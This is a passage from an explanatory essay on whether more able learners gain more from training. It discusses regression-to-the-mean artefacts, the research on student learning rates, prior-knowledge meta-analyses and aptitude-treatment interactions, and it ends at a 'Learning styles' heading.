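To turn this into a correlation, divide by the standard deviations of O1 and D. If both tests are equally noisy, the variance of D is 2·var(e1). The reliability of a test, ρ, is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true ability, so var(e1) = (1 − ρ)·var(O1). Substituting gives

corr(O1, D) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

| Reliability of both tests | Expected correlation if everyone gains the same |
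|---|---|
| 1 (no luck) | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 |
| 0.65 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0 (pure luck) | −0.71 |

Smoleń and colleagues make this case against the compensation literature at length. They note that the reliability of psychological tests rarely exceeds 0.8. Even without compensation, a reliability of about 0.65 would produce a correlation of −0.42, which matches the average Traut and colleagues found. Smoleń and colleagues' printed algebra omits the minus sign in front of e1, which would make the covariance positive, but their simulations are correct.

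That doesn't prove that noise produced the average correlation of −0.42. People's true gains surely differ, and if those differences are unrelated to starting level, they weaken the false correlation that noise creates. Smoleń and colleagues simulated such a case with a reliability of 0.67 and got a correlation of −0.33. Under their assumptions about how much true gains vary, reliability would have to fall to about 0.54 to produce −0.42. So noise probably accounts for a large part of the average correlation, and could account for all of it if the tests were unreliable enough.

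Some published correlations are stronger than −0.71, the formula's limit. For example, one study of 20 older adults reported −0.89. Chance can produce extreme values in samples that small. The correlation also moves towards −1 if scores are much more spread out before training than after. Smoleń and colleagues are suspicious of such strong correlations because two imperfect tests can hardly correlate above 0.8, even if the underlying abilities match perfectly.

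Collecting more data makes the false correlation more likely to be significant. In the simulations without any true compensation, it was typically not significant with 28 people, but it was with 48, 80 or 300. Predicting the second score from the first with a regression line doesn't solve the problem either. If everyone gains the same amount, the true slope is 1, so any slope below 1 looks like compensation. Noise in the first score lowered the estimated slope to 0.67.

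An experiment on electrical brain stimulation shows how much the link between starting ability and gain can depend on how gain is measured. In *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Working Memory Training*, participants practised noticing when an item matched the one three places earlier. With verbal items, their starting accuracy had a correlation of −0.76 with the difference between their first and last scores, but only −0.05 with their rate of learning. Simple difference scores are still common. *Lasting enhancements in neural efficiency by multi-session transcranial direct current stimulation*, from 2023, reports mostly negative correlations of the same kind, both in people who received real stimulation during training and in those who received a sham version.

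### Ceiling effects

Ceiling effects probably narrowed the gap on some reading tests, and they can do the same in the email class. Suppose one employee's test score rises from 60% to 80% after the class, while another, who scored 90% before it, becomes much better at spotting hard forgeries. If the test contains no hard forgeries, the second employee can gain at most 10 points, compared with 20 for the first, however much they learned.

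A ceiling on scores pushes the correlation in the same direction as noise. A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it has the same ceiling unless the added questions are harder. One warning sign is that many people score close to the maximum after training, as the younger adults did in the memory experiment. Lövdén and colleagues accept that the ceiling makes that group's gains from instruction impossible to interpret, so the −0.99 should be set aside.

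### Why a control group may not be enough

The obvious solution is to test a second group twice without training it. Luck affects both groups equally, so if low scorers catch up more in the trained group, the difference must be due to training.

The logic is sound, but the method needs a large sample. Smoleń and colleagues simulated a trained group with strong true compensation (a correlation of −0.57) and a control group with none. A typical study with 80 people in total would not have detected the difference (p = 0.19), and detecting it took 300. This is partly because noise also shrinks the difference between the groups' estimated slopes, which was 0.27 when the true difference was 0.40. Khoo and Muthén (1997) faced this problem when evaluating a programme to improve classroom behaviour, and used estimates of children's underlying starting level in place of their observed scores.

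Smoleń and colleagues criticise studies that compared the link between first score and gain across groups, and recommend comparing the link between first and second scores instead. The choice matters for correlations but not for regression slopes. Switching from the second score to the gain lowers both groups' slopes by exactly 1, so the difference between them stays the same. A correlation, however, depends on how much gains vary as well as on how strongly they depend on the first score, and training can easily change how much they vary.

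A control group doesn't remove ceiling effects, because the training itself brings people up to the ceiling. In the example above, two untrained colleagues would score 60% and 90% both times, while the trained pair go from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 100%. Weaker staff appear to catch up only when they take the class, which is the same pattern real compensation would produce.

### Latent-variable models

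Smoleń and colleagues recommend estimating true ability separately from luck, which requires at least two measurements on each occasion. The company could split its first test into two sets of 25 emails. Luck on one set is independent of luck on the other, so whatever the two scores have in common must come from ability. If the company splits the test after the class in the same way, it can estimate how much true ability varies, how much true gains vary, and how the two are related. Statisticians call true ability and true gain latent variables.

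A cruder version of the idea correlates the gain on one set of emails with the starting score on the other set. Luck in the starting score then doesn't affect the gain, so the false correlation disappears, but noise still weakens any real correlation. In the simulations this method correctly gave zero when there was no compensation, but gave −0.27 when the true figure was −0.57. The latent-variable model was close to the true figure in both cases.

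However, with 28 people and no real compensation, the model's confidence interval ran from −0.72 to 0.83, which rules out almost nothing. The model also doesn't correct for ceiling effects. A model with the same name may not offer the same correction, because researchers can fit a similar one to a single score before training and a single score after. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, which used a model of change in people's ability to judge their own accuracy, acknowledges that its estimate of the effect of starting level may combine regression to the mean, ceiling effects and a real effect.

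### The evidence that survives

By 2018, Smoleń and colleagues could find only two training studies that had used latent-variable models properly, and the two disagreed. One was the memory experiment, which still shows strong compensation from instruction in children and older adults when the younger adults are excluded because of the ceiling. Those groups contained only 50 and 29 people, and Lövdén and colleagues want the result confirmed before anyone relies on it. But the result fits the mechanism well, because imagery is a fairly common way to memorise words, and Lövdén and colleagues suspect that some participants were already using it before the instruction.

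The other study, Guye, De Simoni and von Bastian's *Do Individual Differences Predict Change in Cognitive Training Performance?* (2017), found the reverse in younger adults. It analysed 20 to 25 sessions of working-memory practice in two groups of younger adults (58 and 64 people) and one of older adults (68). People who started higher improved more in both younger groups, but the results for the older group were inconclusive.

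Traut and colleagues' list includes eight simple correlations from the same experiment with younger adults. Seven are negative, ranging from −0.15 to −0.58. The comparison isn't exact, because those correlations may come from different tests, but it suggests that the choice of method can reverse the conclusion.

The way Guye and colleagues measured starting level weakens their finding of magnification. They averaged the first few sessions, so people who learned quickly in those sessions got a higher starting score. When they looked only at the early sessions and used the first as the starting point, the evidence in both younger groups favoured no relationship between starting level and gain. The study is therefore strong evidence against compensation from working-memory practice, but weaker evidence for magnification.

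Karbach and Unger describe another latent-variable study, which did find compensation. Children, younger adults and older adults practised switching between tasks. People who started lower gained more, and differences narrowed both within and between age groups. The same was true on an unpractised switching task. This is probably the best evidence that practice, as opposed to instruction, can help weaker performers most.

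Studies that use other methods disagree. In *Cogmed Training Does Not Generalize to Real-World Benefits*, a trial of commercial memory exercises for adults with hearing aids, the researchers avoided the shared noise by measuring starting level with a separate test of repeating digits backwards. Among the 27 people who did the exercises, those who had scored higher on the digit test improved more on the exercises (a standardised slope of 0.53). *Working Memory Training for Healthy Older Adults* reports compensation on a task much like the one participants practised. Zuber, Joly-Burra and Mahy (2023) found that children with lower starting scores improved more in mental control, which points to compensation, but so did older children, who would normally be more able, which points to magnification.

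*A Systematic Review on Predictors of Working Memory Training Responsiveness* covers healthy older adults. Most of the studies it reviews found that people with lower starting scores benefited more, but it draws no firm conclusion because the studies' methods were weak.

Compensation therefore has reasonable support when instructors teach a memory strategy that some people already use, and when people practise switching between tasks. The support is weakest for working-memory practice, which 18 of the 25 papers in the meta-analysis studied.

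## The case that learners differ in starting point more than in learning rate

Students in the same course may start with very different amounts of knowledge and still improve at much the same pace. If this is typical, neither magnification nor compensation is the rule, and students who start behind mainly need more practice. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case for this view in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They had hoped to identify fast learners and work out what made them fast, but found that the students differed very little in speed.

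### A starting level and a learning rate for every student

Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by 6,946 students in 27 datasets. The students ranged from late elementary school to college and practised maths, science or languages with tutoring software, educational games or online courses. They had usually attended a lecture or done some reading on the topic first. The software corrected mistakes straight away, explained things on request and showed the right answer if a student needed it.

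The researchers divided each course into small skills, because two attempts count as practice of the same thing only if they use the same skill. For example, working out 2 × 8 − 30 requires multiplication and then a subtraction with a negative result. Working out 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first, so a student who works from left to right gets only the first problem right.

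The model predicts whether student i will succeed at a task that uses skill k:

log-odds of success = (θ + θi + βk) + (δ + δi + γk)·T

T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of the overall average (θ), an adjustment for the student (θi) and an adjustment for the skill (βk). The second bracket is the learning rate, or the gain in log-odds per attempt, and has the same three parts. On a graph of log-odds against attempts, each student's progress is a straight line with its own intercept and slope.

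Koedinger and colleagues didn't measure intelligence or any other general ability, but their result would still limit how much such an ability could matter. If every student's δi is close to zero, no student characteristic can make much difference to how much students gain per attempt.

### Attempts needed to reach 80%

The typical student began practice at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 in log-odds per attempt, which is enough to go from 65% to 67%. Koedinger and colleagues defined mastery as 80% correct, or 1.386 in log-odds, so the number of attempts a student needs is

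(1.386 − starting level) / learning rate

The median across datasets was about seven. The researchers then compared students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of either starting level or learning rate, keeping the other at its average.

| Student | Performance | Attempts to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting level, average rate | Starts at 55% | 13.1 |
| High starting level, average rate | Starts at 75% | 3.7 |
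| Low rate, average starting level | First attempt adds 1.7 points | 7.9 |
| High rate, average starting level | First attempt adds 2.6 points | 6.9 |

A student needs more than nine extra attempts to make up for a low starting level and one to make up for a low learning rate. The gap between the two percentiles was 0.83 log-odds for starting level and 0.018 log-odds per attempt for learning rate. A student who starts low but learns fast would therefore need about 46 attempts (0.83/0.018) to catch up with one who starts high but learns slowly.

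Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the learning rates are less similar than the paper's language suggests, and the table gives this some support. The faster student gains about 50% more from the first attempt than the slower one. (This doesn't quite fit with 7.9 and 6.9 attempts, because each figure is a separate median across datasets.) The difference seems small mainly because students need only a few attempts at each skill and differ so much at the start.

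When Koedinger and colleagues ran the method on simulated students with widely varying learning rates, it detected the variation. In the real data, rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. Students' rates did differ somewhat, since allowing each student a separate rate improved the model in 21 of the 27 datasets by one standard criterion and in 15 by a stricter one. Rates varied more in language courses than in maths or science.

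"The same learning rate" here means the same gain in log-odds, which produces unequal gains on other scales. If the students who start at 55% and 75% both learn at the average rate, seven attempts raise the first to about 70% and the second to 85%. The weaker student gains more percentage points (15 versus 10), so a school that cares about the number of mistakes could reasonably call this compensation. However, the stronger student has the higher normalised gain (0.40 versus 0.33).

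### Replications and a different kind of task

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, fitted the same model to data from over 15,000 students practising six geometry topics in ordinary school use. The data came from MATHia, tutoring software from Carnegie Learning, where all three work. They again found large differences in starting level and small ones in learning rate, and concluded that the original finding holds.

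The catch-up time varies a lot by topic, though. The same calculation gives about 190 attempts for the area of composite figures but only about six for the parts of quadrilaterals, where a fast learner could make up for a poor start fairly soon. Simpson and colleagues also found that the model estimated average starting levels imprecisely in several topics, and they advise against accepting its estimates without further checks.

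Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, used the model to ask whether weak maths slows students down in chemistry. They studied 183 community college students in one semester and 279 in the next. Three chemistry instructors rated how much maths each skill involved. In the first semester, the typical student started at 76% accuracy on skills with no maths and 36% on those with the most, but learned the mathematical skills no more slowly than the others. The researchers estimated each student's maths preparation from how sharply their starting accuracy fell as the maths got harder. This estimate had practically no correlation with learning rate in either semester (−0.03 and 0.05).

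Students with more prior knowledge of chemistry did tend to learn faster (correlations of 0.30 and 0.40), which fits the magnification pattern. But learning rates varied so little that the practical effect was slight. In the first semester, a student at the 25th percentile of chemistry knowledge needed about 17 attempts to reach 80%. Learning at the rate typical of the 75th percentile would have reduced that to about 16. The researchers suspect that the better-prepared students were partly relearning material from an earlier course.

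Students with weaker maths also practised less. In the first semester, those at the 25th percentile of maths preparation made about 1,300 attempts and those at the 75th made about 1,570, with a similar difference in the second semester. The gap between students can therefore widen even if everyone gains the same amount per attempt. This fits the 2023 paper's conclusion that achievement gaps come from unequal opportunities to learn, although the software gave all the chemistry students the same opportunities and some used fewer. The researchers suggest that weaker students may take longer on each attempt, have less free time, or be discouraged by mistakes.

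A laboratory study supports the idea of similar learning rates without relying on this model. Han, Thompson and Reber (2025), in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, had adults press keys as circles moved down a screen into target zones. The participants did not know that the circles followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions. They gradually became more accurate on that sequence than on others, which shows they had learned it. The researchers then repeated the test with new sequences, testing each person 2 to 12 times across four experiments.

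People who learned more than average from one sequence were no more likely to do so with the next. The same people did differ consistently on other measures, such as processing speed. Han and colleagues conclude that unconscious learning from practice happens at about the same rate in everyone. But if the learning scores were very noisy, one would also fail to predict the next, even if people really differed. Picking up a sequence without noticing it is also very different from learning algebra.

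### What students learn before they start practising

Skycak's more serious objection is that the model counts anything students learn from a lesson before practice as part of their starting level. Suppose two employees who can only guess which emails are fraudulent take the company's one-hour class and then practise with feedback. Right after the class, one sorts 75% of emails correctly and the other 55%. From then on, both gain 0.09 in log-odds per attempt. The model would give them the same learning rate, even though one learned far more from the class.

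This matters a great deal for whether abler people gain more from the same training, because the class is most of the training in this example. Koedinger and colleagues measured learning from practice with feedback after an initial explanation. Their results are compatible with large differences in how much people learn from the explanation itself.

Koedinger and colleagues think differences in starting level come from earlier practice, such as discussing fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They cite research on mentally rotating shapes in which the learning curves of children and adults match if we assume the adults had already done about 2,000 more practice trials. That explanation is reasonable, but nobody recorded those trials. A student who learned more from the same earlier experience would look just like one who had more experience.

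In the map-symbol task, high-aptitude Army recruits learned the symbols much faster than low-aptitude recruits. Differences in starting knowledge can't explain this, because none of the recruits knew any of the symbols beforehand. But the recruits came from near the two ends of the ability range, while students on the same course have usually met the same entry requirements, so we should expect the recruits to differ more in learning rate.

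Differences in learning rate may also depend on the quality of the practice. According to KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, Koedinger thinks students probably do learn at different rates with pencil and paper, where some are better than others at checking their own work and seeking guidance. Good software does much of the checking and guiding for every student.

### How the choice of data affects the spread of learning rates

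The differences in learning rate may also look small partly because of how the model estimates them. A student's rate is hard to estimate from a handful of attempts, so the model moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there is less data. This makes sense for individual students, because an extreme estimate based on five attempts is probably mostly luck, but it also makes students' learning rates look more alike than they are.

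In a simple case, the model keeps a fraction λ of each student's apparent difference from the average:

λ = σ² / (σ² + s²)

where σ is the true standard deviation of learning rates and s is the typical error in a rate estimated from one student's data alone. The standard deviation of the adjusted estimates is then σ·√λ. If σ is 0.03 and s is 0.06, λ is 0.2, and the adjusted estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.013, less than half the true one.

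Koedinger and colleagues based their main comparison on these adjusted estimates. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted 26 of the 27 datasets and reported the model's direct estimate of σ, which avoids this problem. The median σ was 0.025. With a normal distribution, that implies a gap of about 0.034 between the 25th and 75th percentiles, compared with a median gap of 0.020 in the adjusted estimates. The adjusted estimates therefore probably understate the spread in a typical dataset by about 40%. Correcting for this would cut the catch-up time from about 46 attempts to about 24, which is still a lot of practice.

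Another problem is that students make different numbers of attempts. Many tutoring programs move students on to a new skill once they have mastered the current one, so fast learners leave early and the model has little data on them. Other students continue for hundreds of attempts. In one online college course, only 16% of the practice sequences were longer than ten attempts, but those sequences supplied 80% of the data.

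Long sequences can make learning rates look more alike because people usually improve quickly at first and then level off. Suppose one student gains 0.2 in log-odds per attempt and another gains 0.1, and both stop improving after ten attempts. Over those ten attempts, their slopes differ by 0.1. If we fit a single straight line to each student's first 100 attempts, the slopes fall to about 0.006 and 0.003, and the difference shrinks to about 0.003.

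Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which they could do in 20 datasets. The estimated standard deviation of learning rates rose in 18 of them, with a median increase of 118%, while the standard deviation of starting levels barely changed (a median fall of 1.5%). The average learning rate also rose, from a median of 0.088 to 0.126. In general, the spread of learning rates grew more when the cap removed more data.

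They also fitted the model separately to short sequences (up to ten attempts) and long ones in the nine datasets with enough of both. In all nine, learning rates varied more in the short sequences. In a high-school geometry course, for example, the standard deviation of learning rates was 0.103 in the short sequences and 0.014 in the long ones. Estimates of starting level are more stable because every student makes a first attempt, which remains in the data when later attempts are dropped.

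We can estimate how this changes the original comparison by combining the medians, but only roughly, because they come from different datasets. Raising the typical standard deviation of 0.025 by 118% gives about 0.055. With an average rate of 0.126, a slow learner who starts at 65% would then need about 8 attempts to reach 80%, and a fast learner between 4 and 5. Students with low and high starting levels would need about 9 and 3. Starting level would still matter more than learning rate, but by much less than in the original comparison, where students with low and high starting levels needed 13 and 4 attempts, and slow and fast learners needed 8 and 7.

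The small spread of learning rates clearly depends on which attempts the model includes, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that students really learn at very different rates. The first ten attempts are no truer a sample than the full data, and short sequences may come from unusual students. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether ten randomly chosen attempts would have the same effect as the first ten. Neither Simpson and colleagues' larger sample nor the chemistry study resolves the problem, because both groups of researchers fitted the same model to the same kind of data.

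### Prior knowledge and gains across many studies

The meta-analysis by Simonsmeier and colleagues covers a much wider range of teaching, with 8,776 effect sizes. Its average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was close to zero (−0.06), so learners who started ahead typically stayed ahead without increasing their lead. Learners could still differ enormously in how much they gain if those differences were unrelated to prior knowledge, so the result doesn't show that everyone learns at about the same rate.

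The results behind the average also vary widely. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow, from −0.150 to 0.034, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result could plausibly fall, runs from −0.69 to 0.62. Adding more studies would narrow the confidence interval but would change the prediction interval little, because the prediction interval mostly reflects real differences between studies. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

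No general rule that prior knowledge helps learning, hinders it or makes no difference fits these results. If it always had an effect in the same direction, strong correlations in the opposite direction would be very rare. If it made no difference, nearly all the results would be close to zero apart from sampling error, but only 37% were between −0.10 and 0.10. Another 6% were beyond 0.50 in one direction or the other, and the remaining 57% were in between. Someone planning a new course therefore can't assume from the near-zero average that prior knowledge won't matter.

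The correlations form a single cluster around zero. If the average combined two opposite rules, with correct knowledge always helping and misconceptions always hindering, the correlations should form two clusters, one positive and one negative.

These correlations also have two weaknesses, though neither makes a general rule more plausible. Regression to the mean pushes them downwards, so the true average may be slightly above zero. None of the studies that measured gains assigned prior knowledge at random, so differences in ability or interest could explain some of the correlations.

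### How prior knowledge helps and hinders

Simonsmeier and colleagues list five ways in which prior knowledge can help:

- It directs attention to what matters. An employee who knows how web addresses work will look at the part that identifies the site.
- It makes new information easier to interpret and store.
- It lets people group separate details into one unit, which takes up less working memory. An experienced employee may see an urgent request, a new bank account and a plea for secrecy as a single familiar scam.
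- Knowing which strategies work makes it easier to explore a problem and devise better ones.
- It helps people judge whether a source is credible and a new claim plausible.

They also list five ways in which it can hinder:

- Wrong or incomplete knowledge leads to wrong conclusions. A child who knows that the ground looks flat may conclude that the earth is a disc.
- People look for whatever was useful before and can miss a better solution. An employee who has always checked the sender's name may never look at the link.
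- Long practice makes a procedure automatic and therefore hard to change.
- The more someone knows about a topic, the more related memories there are to get in the way of the right one.
- Correct knowledge of one subject can interfere with learning another, as whole numbers do with fractions.

Several of these effects can happen at once. Experience with scams may help an employee understand the class but also make them too confident in an old rule of thumb. Simonsmeier and colleagues suggest that the helpful and harmful effects often roughly cancel out, which would explain why so many correlations are small. They also suggest that in some studies one kind of effect outweighs the other.

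They also suggest that learners may need a certain minimum of knowledge, and that knowledge beyond it makes little difference. A child can't learn fractions without understanding whole numbers, but doing whole-number sums slightly faster probably doesn't help. Since teachers rarely introduce fractions to children who can't yet count, most studies would include only learners above the minimum and find little relationship between prior knowledge and gains. If this is right, prior knowledge should predict gains better among the weakest learners than among the rest. The meta-analysis couldn't test either explanation.

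It did find that the correlation depended on how demanding the instruction was. Students who knew less at the start tended to gain more when they mainly memorised facts and practised routine problems, while those who knew more tended to gain more when the instruction demanded more thought. The average correlations for the two kinds of instruction were clearly different from each other, though neither was clearly different from zero. How demanding the instruction was explained about 14% of the variation between results.

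## The case that the teaching method decides who gains

Simonsmeier and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of instruction affects which learners gain more. If so, we can't tell whether abler people will gain more from training without knowing how the training is taught. Among the same staff, the abler could gain more than the others from one email security class (magnification) and less from another (compensation).

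### Cronbach's proposal

Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, blamed the neglect of this possibility on a split among psychologists. Experimental psychologists changed people's conditions and compared the average results, counting differences between people as error. Correlational psychologists studied those differences and counted any variation in the treatment as error. So an experimenter could tell a school which method worked better on average, and a correlational psychologist could tell it which pupils would do well under its present method, but neither could tell it which pupils would do better under a different one.

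Looking only at averages can be costly. Suppose half the company's staff are good reasoners, and it tries three versions of the email class:

| Version | Poor reasoners' score | Good reasoners' score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| B | 52% | 84% | 68% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Version C has the best average, so an experimenter would recommend it for everyone. But if poor reasoners take version A and good reasoners take version B, the average is 82%. Cronbach also pointed out that a test can predict very well who will succeed without helping anyone choose a method, because the same method may be best for everybody.

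His example of a real interaction came from Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some children watched a film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and others read the words of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text, a difference nobody could explain. If both groups' scores were equally spread out, a child one standard deviation above average on the mental test would understand about 0.47 standard deviations more from the film, and a child one below would understand that much more from the text.

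Cronbach doubted that general intelligence tests would help much in choosing between teaching methods. The tests predict success in nearly every subject, so he expected them to predict it about equally well under any method, and he thought the aptitudes that mattered were still to be discovered. But researchers later found more interactions with general ability than with any other aptitude, though partly because they studied it most.

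### General ability and structure

Cronbach and the educational psychologist Richard Snow reviewed two decades of this research in a 1977 book. Snow (1976) reported their conclusions in *Research on Aptitudes* while the book was in press. They had no doubt that interactions existed, and some had turned up repeatedly. But researchers understood few of them well, and schools couldn't yet use any.

The most regular finding was that general ability matters more when learners have to organise the material themselves, and less when the teacher or textbook does it for them. Snow listed the kinds of teaching that seemed to change its influence, including these:

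| Type of teaching | Lower-ability learners | Higher-ability learners |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, self-direction, a fast pace, heavy reliance on words | Do badly | Do well |
| All the essentials supplied, tasks broken into parts | Do well | Uncertain |
| Simplified demonstrations or models | Do well | Do badly |
| Diagrams, inserted questions, specialised film or television | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

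In a 1973 experiment, Egan and Greeno taught students to calculate binomial probabilities, such as the chance of exactly three heads in five coin tosses. One group was taught the formula and the other had to infer it from examples. Final test scores depended strongly on mathematical ability and prior knowledge in the group that had to infer the formula, but hardly depended on either in the group that was taught it. The weaker students did especially badly when they had to infer the formula themselves.

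To infer a formula from examples, a student has to decide which features to compare, keep several of them in mind, guess at a rule and check it against the next example. Ability tests measure much the same skills. A teacher who states the rule and demonstrates each step has already done this work, so students who couldn't have done it alone are at much less of a disadvantage. Snow added a motivational explanation in *Lecture 2* (1986). Weaker students tend to give up when a lesson leaves too much to them. More able students may enjoy the challenge. When every step is prescribed, they may lose interest or find that the steps interfere with their own way of working.

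If structure narrows the gap between weaker and abler learners, the weaker ones may be doing better or the abler ones may be doing worse. Both happened in experiments by Gavriel Salomon that Snow describes. Students practised noticing details in complex paintings. Some saw a film that zoomed in on one detail after another, and others listed the details they could see. The film helped students who had noticed few details at the start, but those who were already good at this did better without it.

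Structured teaching may also change what students learn. Mayer, Stiehl and Greeno found that students with low scores on a probability pretest did better when taught a formula, while high scorers did better when taught the general concepts. The researchers concluded that low scorers should get the formula if the aim is to learn as much as possible now. But the formula gave students skill without much understanding, so it didn't prepare them for later lessons. In a 1949 study, some third-graders who had learned arithmetic by rote seemed unable to benefit from explanations afterwards. A method that narrows the gap between low and high scorers in one course may therefore widen it in the next.

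Later evidence on structure is mixed. Kowollik (2009), in *The Interaction between General Cognitive Ability and Training Structure*, pooled 15 studies that had tested the interaction directly. A second analysis used 51 studies that reported how strongly ability correlated with training success, and compared more structured courses with less structured ones. When the outcome was a practical skill, ability mattered less in structured training, as Cronbach and Snow would expect, but the courses also differed in content, which could explain the result. When the outcome was cognitive, ability mattered more in structured training. Both effects were small, and Kowollik concluded that adapting the structure of training to people's ability isn't worth the effort.

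The experiment on teaching children to design fair tests also goes against Cronbach and Snow's view. The advantage of explicit lessons over exploring alone seemed slightly larger for good reasoners than for other children. This may be because hardly any children work out the principle without help, so ability makes little difference to what they learn from exploring.

The small differences in learning rate that Koedinger and colleagues found fit Cronbach and Snow's view, because the software gave students a lot of guidance. So the pattern isn't universal, though it probably holds for some kinds of teaching.

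### Aids that enhance ability and aids that compensate for it

Suppose the company installs an email program that shows the real destination next to every link. Staff who always checked links gain nothing, but those who found checking too difficult benefit because the program replaces the ability they lacked. If the company instead installs a program that lists every server a message has passed through, only staff who can already interpret such a list will benefit.

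Researchers who study learning from pictures call these two patterns ability as compensator and ability as enhancer. The ability is usually spatial ability, which includes picturing objects and rotating them mentally. An animation of a pump, for example, shows movements that a reader of a still diagram has to imagine. If ability works as a compensator, people with high spatial ability can cope with the still diagram, so the animation mostly helps everyone else. If it works as an enhancer, people need a certain amount of spatial ability to follow the animation, so those with little of it gain nothing.

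*Unifying the Ability-as-Compensator and Ability-as-Enhancer Hypotheses* (Kühl, Fehringer and Münzer, 2022) shows that the evidence supports both hypotheses. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis of 27 experiments from 19 papers, in which animations helped people with low spatial ability more than people with high spatial ability, the compensator pattern. But four of the papers had reported the enhancer pattern, and five had reported no significant interaction. Later results are mixed in the same way. In one study of knot tying, only people with high spatial ability learned better from an animation than from still pictures.

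Kühl and colleagues propose that both patterns are parts of a single curve. The better design helps people of medium ability most, because people with very little ability can't use it and people with a lot don't need it. A study that compares low with medium ability will then find the enhancer pattern, and one that compares medium with high will find the compensator pattern.

A straight-line equation can't represent this, so they let performance under each design curve with ability. When we subtract one curve from the other, the benefit of the better design for a learner of ability A has the form

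benefit = c0 + c1·A − c2·A²

If c2 is positive, the benefit rises to a peak at A = c1/(2·c2) and then falls. For example, if c0 = 0.4, c1 = 0 and c2 = 0.1, with everything in standard deviations, the benefit of the better design is 0.4 for an average learner, 0.3 for a learner one standard deviation above or below average, and zero for a learner two above or below. Fitting the standard equation to a sample spread evenly around the average would show no interaction.

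Kühl and colleagues found the predicted curve in a new experiment with a spatial task and in pooled data from four earlier experiments on learning from text and pictures. The results of the fair-test lessons also fit the curve, since the lessons had a clear effect only on pupils whose aptitudes were neither all low nor all high.

However, the scale of the test could produce the same curve. Suppose a better design adds 1 to everyone's log-odds of answering correctly. Someone at 5% rises to about 12%, someone at 50% to 73%, and someone at 95% to 98%. The middle learner gains 23 percentage points and the others about 7 and 3, even though everyone's odds improved by the same factor. The proposal is also hard to refute unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as low, medium and high ability for the task, because otherwise almost any interaction can be read as one half of the curve.

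### Interactions that depend on further conditions

By 1975 Cronbach had become much more pessimistic. An interaction between ability and method may itself depend on the subject, the teacher or the students' anxiety, and each of those effects may depend on something else. Cronbach wrote that "generalizations decay", meaning that findings that hold in one place and time may not hold in another.

Two classroom studies that Snow describes show the difficulty. In the first, by Peterson, one teacher taught a two-week social studies unit to four high-school classes with 94 students in all. The classes differed in how much structure the teacher provided and how much the students took part. Earlier studies had found that anxious students did better when the teacher took charge. In Peterson's study, the effect of the teaching style depended on the combination of anxiety and ability, not on either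 alone. Teaching with little structure and little participation was by far the worst style for able, anxious students and for less able, calm ones. It was by far the best for able, calm students and for less able, anxious ones.

Snow suggested that students learn best when they are moderately aroused. A teacher's direction reassures able but anxious students that they are doing the right thing, and it pushes calm but less able ones to do the work. Able, calm students are alert enough to organise their own work. This is plausible, but it doesn't as easily explain why less able, anxious students did well when the teacher left them alone.

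In the second study, Porteus followed 56 students through two year-long courses with the same teacher. In economics, a similar interaction between ability and anxiety was clearest on the first test and faded somewhat afterwards. In educational philosophy, it was absent on the first test and clearest in the final essay. The teaching also changed during the year, because the teacher was unwilling to let students fail and gave more help to those who were supposed to direct their own work.

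Two studies found a similar pattern, which is encouraging, but both were very small for the purpose. Four teaching styles, two levels of ability and two levels of anxiety make 16 combinations, so 94 students works out to about six per combination.

### Why most studies are too small

Even a simple interaction takes far more people to detect than an average effect. Suppose the company tests N people. Half take the email class and half don't, and half of each group are good reasoners. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores within each group. The average effect of the class is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is

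√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect on good reasoners minus the effect on poor reasoners. That involves four averages, each based on only N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4·σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as noisy. Noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the company needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect. If the interaction is only half as large, the noise has to halve again, which means quadrupling the sample again, to 16 times the original.

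For example, suppose the class improves scores by 0.625 standard deviations for good reasoners and 0.375 for poor ones. Good reasoners then gain two-thirds more than poor ones, which most people would consider a large difference. The average effect is 0.5 and the interaction is 0.25. The company needs about 126 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

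With only 126 people, the chance of detecting the interaction is about 11%. The estimate would have to reach about 0.70, nearly three times the true value, to be statistically significant. So when a small study reports an interaction, the reported size is probably much too large, and a repeat of the study probably won't detect the interaction.

Using each person's actual reasoning score, instead of dividing people into two groups, reduces the number of people needed from 2,000 to roughly 1,300 if the benefit changes steadily with ability. Edelsbrunner and colleagues note that early researchers in the field advised having more than 100 learners in each condition. With 200 people in total, the company would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the interaction, even if it used the actual scores.

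This makes negative results hard to interpret. Edelsbrunner and colleagues mention a journal's special issue on interactions in special education, in which a large part of the analyses found nothing significant. Those methods may have helped all children equally, but studies of ordinary size would often have missed a difference in benefit.

### Learning styles

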